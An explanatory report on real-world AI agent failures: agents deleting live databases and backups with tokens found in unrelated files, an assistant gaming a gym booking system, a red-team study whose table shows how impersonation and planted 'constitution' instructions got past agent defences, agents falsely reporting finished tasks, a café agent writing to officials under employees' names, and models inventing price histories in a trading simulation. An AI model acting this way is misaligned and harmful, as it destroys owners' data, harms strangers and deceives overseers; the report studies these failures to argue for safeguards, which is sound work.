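2. It ran into a mismatch between credentials and set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
3. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
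4. The token also gave access to everything else in the Railway account. The agent used it to send a single request to delete the volume, which contained the live database.
5. Railway's system carried out the request at once. Deletions from its dashboard waited 48 hours, but the older route that the agent used had no delay.
6. The backups attached to the volume disappeared from view too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

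The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane thought the backups were gone because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and says it recovered everything. Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as "apparently in full".

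The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Railway is better placed to know what it offered, but narrower tokens will protect few customers if they're hard to find.

The accounts of how long the recovery took are easier to reconcile. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later still didn't know whether recovery was possible. Cooper says his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, and Crane now agrees, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. PocketOS therefore spent far longer waiting for an answer than Railway spent restoring the data.

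### A live database in place of a disposable one

The accident on 28 July 2026 involved a command that doesn't sound dangerous. A developer reworking a personal website had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database. The agent could run commands and repair its structure without asking.

For part of the work, the agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to databases. To compare two versions of a database's structure, Prisma replayed old changes in a "shadow database", a disposable copy that it wiped at the start of every run. The agent requested such a comparison but gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma wiped all 22 live tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. A filter that looked for words such as "delete" would probably have let the command through.

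These details come from Antipov's (2026) Russian article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, whose title quotes the agent admitting that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The agent stopped and told the developer what it had done, which was better than the false reassurance or false despair that agents have given in other accidents. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

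The story is based on the developer's own posts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, bases its entry on three reports and describes the companies' roles as alleged. Public debate has focused more on whether to blame the agent, Prisma or the developer than on what happened.

### The missing television season

In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the final cut of an entire season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. According to the newspaper's sources, the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to a server. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, repeats the claim but does not give the agent's task or exact permissions, so readers cannot tell from the article which step went wrong.

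Mia Lindqvist, programme director at the broadcaster TV4, denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed human error. A person could still have made the mistake while using AI, but the case is weak evidence about agents. It is fairly good evidence about untested backups, since Lindqvist said the big problem was that the backup hadn't worked. The raw footage survives, but Mastiff has to edit the season again, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to next year.

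### Harm that a backup can't repair

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case from August in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve them outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) classes this as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its goal in a way that the user didn't intend.

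The harm was small, but it affected a stranger who had not chosen to use an agent. In practice, an agent's scope includes any weakness it can find in other people's systems. Here, the user could have required approval for each booking, but only the gym or its software supplier could have fixed the loophole.

Attackers can also use an agent's access against its owner. After a theft in October 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance reported that the thieves had hijacked one of its AI tools while preparing for the theft.

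### Two weeks of trying to break agents

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, and 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Each agent had its own email account, long-term memory and an isolated virtual computer on which it could run any command. The agents talked to people and one another on the chat service Discord. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

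The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. The agents had some defences, but a slightly different approach often got past them:

| What the agents resisted | What worked |
|---|---|
| A direct request for a social security number in an email | A request for the whole email, which also contained bank and medical details |
| A stranger who took the owner's display name in the same chat channel | The same trick in a new private channel, where the agent deleted its memory files and handed over administrator access |
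| Malicious instructions in coded text or an image | Instructions added to a "constitution" that the agent had helped to write, after which it removed people from the chat server |
| A request to watch some files until they stopped changing, which the agent ended after about three minutes | A request for two agents to answer each other's messages, which they did for at least nine days |

The agents also took orders from people who had no authority over them. One researcher invented a deadline and got a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the request, and then the full text of nine.

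In another test, a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. Under pressure from the researcher, and with the researcher's approval, it reset its entire local email set-up, which locked it out of its owner's mail. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox. In several tests, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. A supervisor who relied on their reports would have missed the failures.

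The study makes agents look worse than they would in ordinary use, because skilled people were trying to break them and the software was at an early stage. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents rarely took initiative without detailed instructions. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that these failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do or document every unsuccessful attack. The failures are still relevant well outside a laboratory, because a company's customer-service agent will meet strangers who lie about who they are.

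### How the deletions happened

In the deletions with a known cause, an agent doing routine work took a drastic step or misjudged what a step would affect, and its access extended to the live system. At Replit and PocketOS, it had also just run into an obstacle. A single barrier might have been enough to stop each accident:

| Accident | Missing barrier | What the companies did or now offer |
|---|---|---|
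| Replit | Separate databases for testing and real use | Automatic separation, easier restoration and a mode in which the agent can only plan |
| Amazon | A second person's approval | Mandatory review by a colleague for access to live systems |
| PocketOS | A narrow token, or a delay before deletion | A 48-hour delay on deletions, whichever route the request takes |
| July 2026 | A separate test database, or read-only access | A new version of Prisma that needs no shadow database |

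These measures apply least privilege and reversibility, and none requires a more competent agent. The barrier has to stop the action itself, because written warnings can fail. Lemkin's eleven did, and so did the rules against destructive commands that Crane says PocketOS and Cursor had given their agent. Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) explains why warnings from tools also fail. When some database tools refuse a dangerous command, their error message includes the option that overrides the refusal, and an agent trying to finish its task can use it.

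Backups failed for a similar reason when the agent could access them. DeepakNess' *Claude Code wiped entire production database* describes another case, in which Claude Code deleted an online course platform's database, containing 2.5 years of students' work, along with its automatic snapshots. PocketOS was saved by copies that the agent could not access.

### Whether to blame the agent or its permissions

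Amazon blames permissions. Madden, who works for Prisma, calls such accidents "tool failures" because the tools have long offered commands that can accidentally destroy everything. Cooper called the PocketOS agent a "rogue customer AI", but acknowledged that Railway's older route had lacked the delay.

All three have a commercial interest in their answer. Amazon sells Kiro, Madden is promoting the new version of Prisma, and Railway wants customers to trust its hosting. Madden does concede that older versions of Prisma suggested wiping the database when they could not handle its state, which makes the argument somewhat more credible.

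The agents' poor judgement contributed to these accidents, as did their permissions, and better agents would have caused fewer of them. An ordinary script with Crane's token would have kept managing domains. It would not have searched unrelated files for a password or deleted a volume to fix a mismatch. Amazon is right that a person could have deleted the same environment, but according to the Financial Times, nobody told Kiro to do it.

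Even so, permissions are usually the better place to start. A narrower token would have protected PocketOS whether the agent was careless, hijacked or pursuing a goal of its own. Crane stresses that the company was already paying for the most capable model on the market. Three months later, a newer Anthropic model destroyed another live database. The problem is not confined to Anthropic's models. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped a database while trying to reset a password.

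Nearly all of the changes the companies made concern access or recovery, which supports this view. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Railway can change its deletion rules in a week but can't retrain Claude.

Permissions help less when the agent needs the dangerous access to do its job, as an assistant that answers someone's email needs to read it. The agent that disclosed the social security number had legitimate access to the message and gave it to the wrong person. Software could verify who was asking, such as by checking a permanent user ID instead of a display name. But if a genuine colleague asks for too much, the agent still has to recognise which details are private. Whoever sets the permissions should therefore bear most of the responsibility for deletions and payments, while the agent's judgement matters much more for correspondence.

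### Why incident lists give no failure rate

These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. The failure rate for risky actions is

*I* / (*q* × *N*)

where *I* is the number of incidents on a list, *q* is the share of all incidents that reach the list, and *N* is the number of risky actions that agents took. A list supplies only *I*. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from a company that sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. If agents took 10 million risky actions and a tenth of the incidents became public, about one action in 5,300 went wrong. If they took a billion and half the incidents became public, the rate was about one in 2.7 million. Both sets of assumptions are invented, and the list is compatible with either.

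The share of failures that becomes public probably varies widely. Lemkin and Crane posted their stories themselves, and Crane's reached millions of people. Amazon's outage became news two months later because insiders spoke to a newspaper. People have little reason to publicise a deletion that a colleague reversed in five minutes, so lists of incidents probably miss most failures and overstate how severe a typical one is. A rising count may mean only that more people are using agents.

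The entries can be wrong. OECD's AI-generated *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), also AI-generated, records significant data loss and the deletion of all backups, but that damage turned out to be reversible too. A researcher who used these entries to work out how often agents do irreversible damage would wrongly count both cases. The researcher would also have to decide whether Amazon's outage and the Swedish deletion count as agent failures.

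### What companies would have to report

Waymo can publish a crash rate because it knows how many miles its cars have driven. For office agents, the equivalent of miles would be a count of each kind of risky action they take, such as deleting a database, paying a supplier or emailing an outsider. Such counts are feasible, since Anthropic has estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it examined were irreversible.

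Hosting companies could start with deletions. Railway now holds them for 48 hours, so it could count how many its customers undo. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a year customers reversed 600 of 200,000 deletions made by agents (0.3%) and 1,000 of 500,000 made by people (0.2%). That would suggest that agents make mistakes about one and a half times as often as people. With real figures, Railway could test whether agents are any worse than the engineers they replace, which Amazon's comparison with manual errors does not settle.

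Railway would first have to know who sent each request to produce these figures. At the time of the PocketOS accident, its system treated an agent with a valid token exactly like a person or a script. Some reversals would also come from customers who had simply changed their minds, and the count would leave out any customer who noticed a mistake on the third day.

For each failure, companies would also need to record the model and its permissions, whether a person had approved the action, how long it took someone to notice, and how much they recovered. They should include near misses, since an agent that tries to delete a live database and fails only because its token has expired has shown the same poor judgement as one that succeeds. An outside auditor would have to compare the reports with system logs, because companies have a reason to leave out embarrassing cases and agents sometimes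 give false accounts of what they did. Leaked messages and mistaken payments would need separate counts, because records of undone actions would not include them.

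## AI in charge of shops, buildings, markets and machinery

A shop or a cooling plant keeps running while an AI makes decisions about it, so a small error can continue to do damage until somebody spots it, whereas a deletion takes seconds and somebody usually notices it soon afterwards. Stopping the AI can also do harm, because a café with no manager runs out of bread and a data centre with no cooling can overheat within minutes.

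An error that nobody notices can cost more than an alarming one. An agent that wastes $20 an hour on unneeded stock for three weeks wastes about $10,000, more than twice what a fault costing $1,000 an hour would cost in a morning.

### Claude's shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI behaves when it runs businesses. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, contacted wholesalers and answered customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero.

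The agent had a broad remit but could affect very little. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and secretly acted as its wholesaler, and its email tool could not send real emails. At worst, it could waste its money and annoy Anthropic's employees.

The net value of the shop run by the AI agent fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The steepest drop came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which started a craze. The agent bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount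 codes but was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, the agent invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or why it ended, so it may well happen again. A list of situations a shopkeeping agent might meet would probably not have included this one.

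### Why the second phase went better

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described a second phase in December. By then the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and it rarely had a week with a loss anymore. Anthropic had switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It had also given the agent a customer database, a proper web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and a display of what each item had cost.

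One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from a more competent model.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, became the shop's chief executive and was supposed to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds and credits both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Cash approved roughly 89% of requests to treat customers leniently and refused more than a hundred. In one motivational message, it miscalculated the gap to its sales target by $63.55. Anthropic points out that Cash ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and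 shared many of its blind spots. Till software that blocked sales below cost would have been a better supervisor, at least for prices.

The agents were still unprepared for some situations. Both were ready to lock in a price for a large delivery of onions in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Running even an office snack shop with near-total competence would therefore require knowing some obscure laws.

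Anthropic never gave the agent a way to pay suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase. The agent therefore made its profits under supervision and from friendly customers, many of whom had grown tired of trying to trick it. Wall Street Journal reporters, who had not tired of trying, talked their version of the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

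### Shops and online businesses in 2026

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, a corporate credit card and $100,000. By September, $60,000 was left. Slashdot quotes visitors from SFGate and IEEE Spectrum who found almost no customers. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist, though he also called Luna a decent manager. Luna mistook a built-in electrical cover for a stray coaster and repeatedly asked him to pick it up. He sometimes ignored its requests, which is a useful safeguard.

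In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes the company's shops as having no human decision-makers, which seems too strong for this decision.

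An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, is in charge of a café that opened in Stockholm in mid-April. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used (Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). An Andon Labs employee blamed the limited amount of text the model can consider at once, because Mona forgets old orders once they fall outside that limit. Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, and suggested using a high-speed oven before the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode (quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

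Those orders explain little of the café's losses. In May, less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, after sales of about $5,700. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. The November figures are more worrying because those costs should be over by now. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

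Mona's most worrying mistake was writing to the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that after someone told Mona to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. A spending limit caps how much money an agent can waste, but it does not prevent deception like this, which cost nothing.

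Online businesses have done no better. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published this month, three of the newest models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards and browsers, and no human help, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money:

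| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending the least. Few people could make a new company profitable in 77 hours either, so the test is weak evidence of whether agents can run a business. It does show that a ranking by profit can reward an agent for hardly trying. The total loss was $2,742 of the $15,000, which the owners could easily afford.

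Agents with fewer rules did more harm. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs says it voided all the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and bombarded them with emails. The budget limited the owner's loss but did not protect strangers from the invoices and emails.

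Simulated shops look much more successful than Claudius's shop, which lost money because Claudius was too obliging. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol turned $500 into an average of $14,428 over a simulated year. But it kept goods it had not paid for, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use on suppliers. If a trial measured only profit, these results would look like progress, even though the newer models made money partly by cheating.

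### Cooling a data centre every five minutes

Google has let a much narrower AI run a far more important process. In 2016, it began using neural networks from DeepMind to recommend settings for the equipment that cools its data centres. Operators had to carry out the recommendations themselves and found this too much work, so Google gave the system direct control. DeepMind's 2018 account describes a regular cycle:

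1. Every five minutes, the system takes a snapshot of the cooling equipment from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The system rejects settings about which it is too uncertain, along with any that break limits the operators have set. It then picks the most economical of the rest.
4. It sends those settings to the data centre, where a separate local controller checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.
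5. Operators can end AI control at any time, and the plant then goes back to the ordinary rules that ran it before.

Energy used for cooling fell by about 12% at first and by around 30% after nine months, as the system gathered more data. These are Google's own figures, measured against the plant's earlier performance. They cover only cooling, so the saving on the whole electricity bill was much smaller. DeepMind could probably have saved more, but it kept the system within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed.

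The fallback matters as much as the limits. When operators switch the AI off, the data centre loses some savings but stays cool, so they have little reason to hesitate. Mona has no such fallback, because somebody has to learn what it ordered before taking over. The local controller also has an easier job than a shop's supervisor because it can compare a water temperature with a fixed limit, though a setting within the limits may still waste electricity. A café could use a similar check by having ordinary software reject any order for more than 200 gloves, but it would also need rules for other products, such as eggs.

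Other companies have since used similar control. In 2022, DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane reported savings of 9% and 13% from tests in two other facilities, well below Google's 30%. Meta reported in 2024 that its own version had cut supply fans' energy use by 20% in a pilot region. Jim Gao, who led DeepMind's data-centre work, co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for data centres and industrial plants.

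The technique is also used in chemical plants. In 2022, an AI from the Japanese company Yokogawa controlled a distillation column without human intervention for 35 days. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, adopted it for regular use the following year. A mistake in this process could be dangerous, but the AI's job is very limited. It adjusts a few valves in one column and, like Google's system, doesn't need to interpret text such as emails.

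### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A limited job is not always enough. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It had no intelligence in any sense used here. The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, reconstructed the failure in a 2013 order:

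1. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when it had filled an order, and did not retest it.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
3. When the market opened, the eighth server responded to the signal by running Power Peg, which kept buying and selling without registering that it had already filled the orders.
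4. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

While handling 212 customer orders, SMARS made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that Knight did not own. Investors rescued the firm within days, and a competitor bought it the next year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

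Knight's account for collecting the unwanted shares was supposed to hold no more than $2 million, but no software enforced this limit. At that morning's average pace, SMARS passed it in about a second, too fast for any supervisor to react. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

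The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Stopping the program in half the time would have saved roughly $230 million, while an automatic block on the account could have prevented nearly all of the loss. The fourth step also weakens the case for relying on a human override. Knight's staff could intervene, but they misunderstood the fault and made it worse. Google's operators have an easier choice because they can return to a known state without diagnosing the fault.

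Knight's program, SMARS, had almost no generality but could send orders to the whole stock market. A large system built from limited services, as Drexler recommends, would therefore still need a limit on how much each service can do per second. A general agent with the same access could be more dangerous in some ways, but it could do this much damage without being cleverer than SMARS.

### General models and physical equipment

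Language models have entered factories and power stations mostly as assistants to the people who run them. Laboratories have let them go further:

| Setting | What the general model does | What acts on the equipment | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | Siemens' Industrial Copilot drafts programs for machine controllers | Engineers check the program, and an ordinary controller runs it | Working deployment |
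| Nuclear power | A tool at California's Diablo Canyon plant searches technical documents | The plant's existing staff and systems | Working deployment |
| Electricity grid | California's grid operator tried out software that reads reports of outages | Human operators | Pilot in 2025 |
| Laboratories | GPT-5 designed experiments for the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks | Laboratory robots, after software checked each design | Research trial in early 2026 |
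| Robots | Claude helped people to program a robot dog | The robot, at the team's command | Research experiment in 2025 |

The Ginkgo trial comes closest to a general model in charge of a physical process. Over six rounds, GPT-5 proposed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein, using the results of each round to design the next. The cost of producing the protein fell by 40%. This is impressive, but the trial lacked much of what makes a cooling plant or a busy shop difficult to run. A failed mixture in a small well cost little, and the robots could wait between rounds.

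Coscientist, an earlier system that Boiko and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, used GPT-4 to plan and run chemical reactions, but people still moved the sample plates between machines by hand.

Robots are harder, because a wrong command takes effect as soon as the robot moves. For its first robot-dog experiment in August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided people who were not robotics experts into a team with Claude and a team without it. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) recall in *Project Fetch* that the team with Claude got more done and worked faster. That team's robot also nearly ran into the other team's table, because the team had told it to walk forward at one metre a second for five seconds without allowing for how close the table was. A sensor that stops the robot near an obstacle would prevent this sort of accident whether the command came from Claude or a person.

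Some robots already do regular work. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, though this was one repetitive task in a fixed place. Videos of humanoids tidying kitchens or folding laundry are weaker evidence of regular work, since they seldom show how many attempts failed or how often a person stepped in.

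### Who may give commands to equipment

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises against using language models to make safety decisions. *Operational technology* is the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as the running of pumps, turbines and production lines.

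According to the guidance, models that predict a measurement or detect a fault are typically used near the equipment, while language models are more typical of the business systems above it, where they might analyse records or draft work orders. The agencies consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions. People remain responsible for safety, and operators should be able to bypass the AI or return to manual control. The agencies also prefer plants to send data out to an outside AI, so that it needs no permanent connection into the plant's network. Similarly, the six-agency guidance of May 2026 confines agents to low-risk tasks.

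This advice is not binding, and it allows a language model to suggest a setting that a person or a separate controller then checks. That seems the right limit. Many chemical plants already keep the emergency shutdown system separate from the one that runs equipment day to day, so a fault in ordinary control cannot disable the shutdown. A general agent could propose a lower water temperature through the ordinary system, but it should not be able to change the temperature at which the plant shuts down.

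An agent with access to the engineers' computers might get around this arrangement. If it drafts the controller's program and a tired engineer approves the draft, it may have changed the limits without sending a command to a machine. Plants that use copilots therefore need to protect the safety program from edits as carefully as they protect the equipment from commands.

### What a convincing trial would involve

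The cooling system of a large office building would be a good place to try out a general agent. It runs continuously, has measurable limits and already has an ordinary controller to fall back on. The agent would also do related work, such as reading tenants' complaints, ordering parts and arranging repairs, because otherwise a narrow system could do the whole job.

For the first year, the agent would only propose actions while the ordinary controller ran the building, so that the trial covered every season. At one decision every five minutes, it would make about 105,000 proposals, and engineers would count those that would have damaged equipment or overheated a room. In the second year, the agent would take control on randomly chosen days, with a separate controller checking its settings and a firm cap on its spending. The days would be chosen at random because a mild month would make whichever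 system was running look better.

The testers would also create problems on purpose. They could make a sensor report a false temperature, cut the network connection, or send a message from a fake building manager who wants the alarms turned off. They should interrupt the agent halfway through a repair order and time how long a person takes to work out what it has done and continue the job. Based on the shop trials, they could also give the agent an instruction that it has to remember months later.

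Testers should report the agent's behaviour separately from that of its safeguards. If the separate controller blocks 500 dangerous settings and nothing overheats, the trial has shown that the controller works. The agent should pass only if it rarely proposes anything dangerous and its combined energy, repair and model bills are no higher than those of the existing arrangement. Testers should also record any harm to tenants and suppliers, because it may not appear in the accounts, just as Mona's emails to the licensing department would not have appeared in the café's.

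One building would not be enough, because even a hundred thousand decisions made there during one heatwave would be nearly the same test repeated. It is safer to count years of operation than decisions. By the earlier 3/*n* calculation, 30 buildings that ran for a year without a serious accident would show that the rate was probably below one accident per building every ten years. The buildings would need different equipment and climates, because 30 copies of the same agent in similar buildings could all share a fault that the year's weather never exposed.

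Half the buildings could use a narrow controller for the cooling and let the general agent handle only complaints, parts and repairs. If they saved as much energy as buildings where the general agent also ran the cooling, with fewer dangerous proposals, owners would have no reason to let the general agent set the temperatures. Owners would have a reason if the general agent saved more energy by combining the two kinds of work, for example by noticing from complaints that a sensor was wrong, without more accidents.

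## How failures could become catastrophic: accidents and wrong goals

An agent that overheats one office building causes an expensive accident, but the owner can repair the damage. A failure becomes catastrophic only if it reaches many places at once or lasts so long that people can't undo it. Broad scope makes both more likely, because the agent can affect more systems and more of them depend on it to work.

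The kind of failure matters too. An agent may make erratic mistakes, or it may steadily pursue something its owner doesn't want and look for ways around the safeguards.

### Erratic errors and consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how far AI models' failures are erratic. They had each model attempt the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

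error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. *Incoherence* is the paper's term for the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0%, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 100%, where its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose a shop's fridges should be at 4 °C, and three agents each set the temperature many times:

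| Agent's settings | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 °C | 7 °C | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Half at 4 °C, half at 8 °C | 6 °C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Half at 1 °C, half at 7 °C | 4 °C | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Subtracting three degrees from every setting corrects the first agent's mistake, but until somebody notices it, every fridge is too warm. The third agent's settings are right on average, but half its fridges are too warm and no fixed correction would help. A rule that rejects any setting above 5 °C would catch the dangerous settings of all three agents.

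Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked the same question about its own disconnection.

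On all these tasks, failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions call for longer reasoning, so difficulty might have explained this pattern. To check, the researchers compared attempts at the same science question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions than usual.

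Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

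Hägele and colleagues see this as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They did the research in summer 2025, so the models they studied are all old now.

### Problems with the measure

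Critics objected that this isn't incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, while a system that is almost never wrong could score close to 100% incoherent if its few errors were scattered. Good poker players also vary their play on purpose. The researchers accepted part of this criticism. In their summary, they now use the term "error incoherence", explain that it describes what errors look like rather than how often they happen, and call the relationship with model intelligence inconsistent.

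The measure is particularly misleading about occasional misbehaviour. Suppose an agent does something it should never do in a fraction *p* of its runs. With the squared-error version, which Hägele and colleagues used for software repairs, the error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The incoherence is therefore 1 − *p*, however purposefully the agent misbehaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a British government security test, which would score as 79% incoherent. But if a company ran 1,000 copies on similar work, about 200 might do the same, and each could pursue its aim competently from start to finish.

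One of the researchers has argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome people don't want. This holds for a model that deceives in most runs, but not for one that waits for a rare opportunity to deceive.

Task difficulty may still explain part of the result. A short chain of reasoning might support only one or two answers to a given question, whereas a long one could support any of them. The answers from longer attempts would then be more scattered because of the question, whichever model was answering. A company could still use the link between long reasoning and scattered errors to help predict how its agent will fail, but the link wouldn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

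The link fits the Princeton finding that agents often fail at tasks they have solved before. It also suggests that averaging repeated answers could make agents more reliable at some work. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. A company can average several of an agent's sales forecasts, but it can't use this method for one-off actions such as paying a supplier.

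### Competence in pursuit of a wrong goal

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that AI's abilities will not stop at the human level, and that systems far above it will very likely pursue goals, which will very likely be the wrong ones. The institute expects human extinction if researchers build such systems with anything like today's methods.

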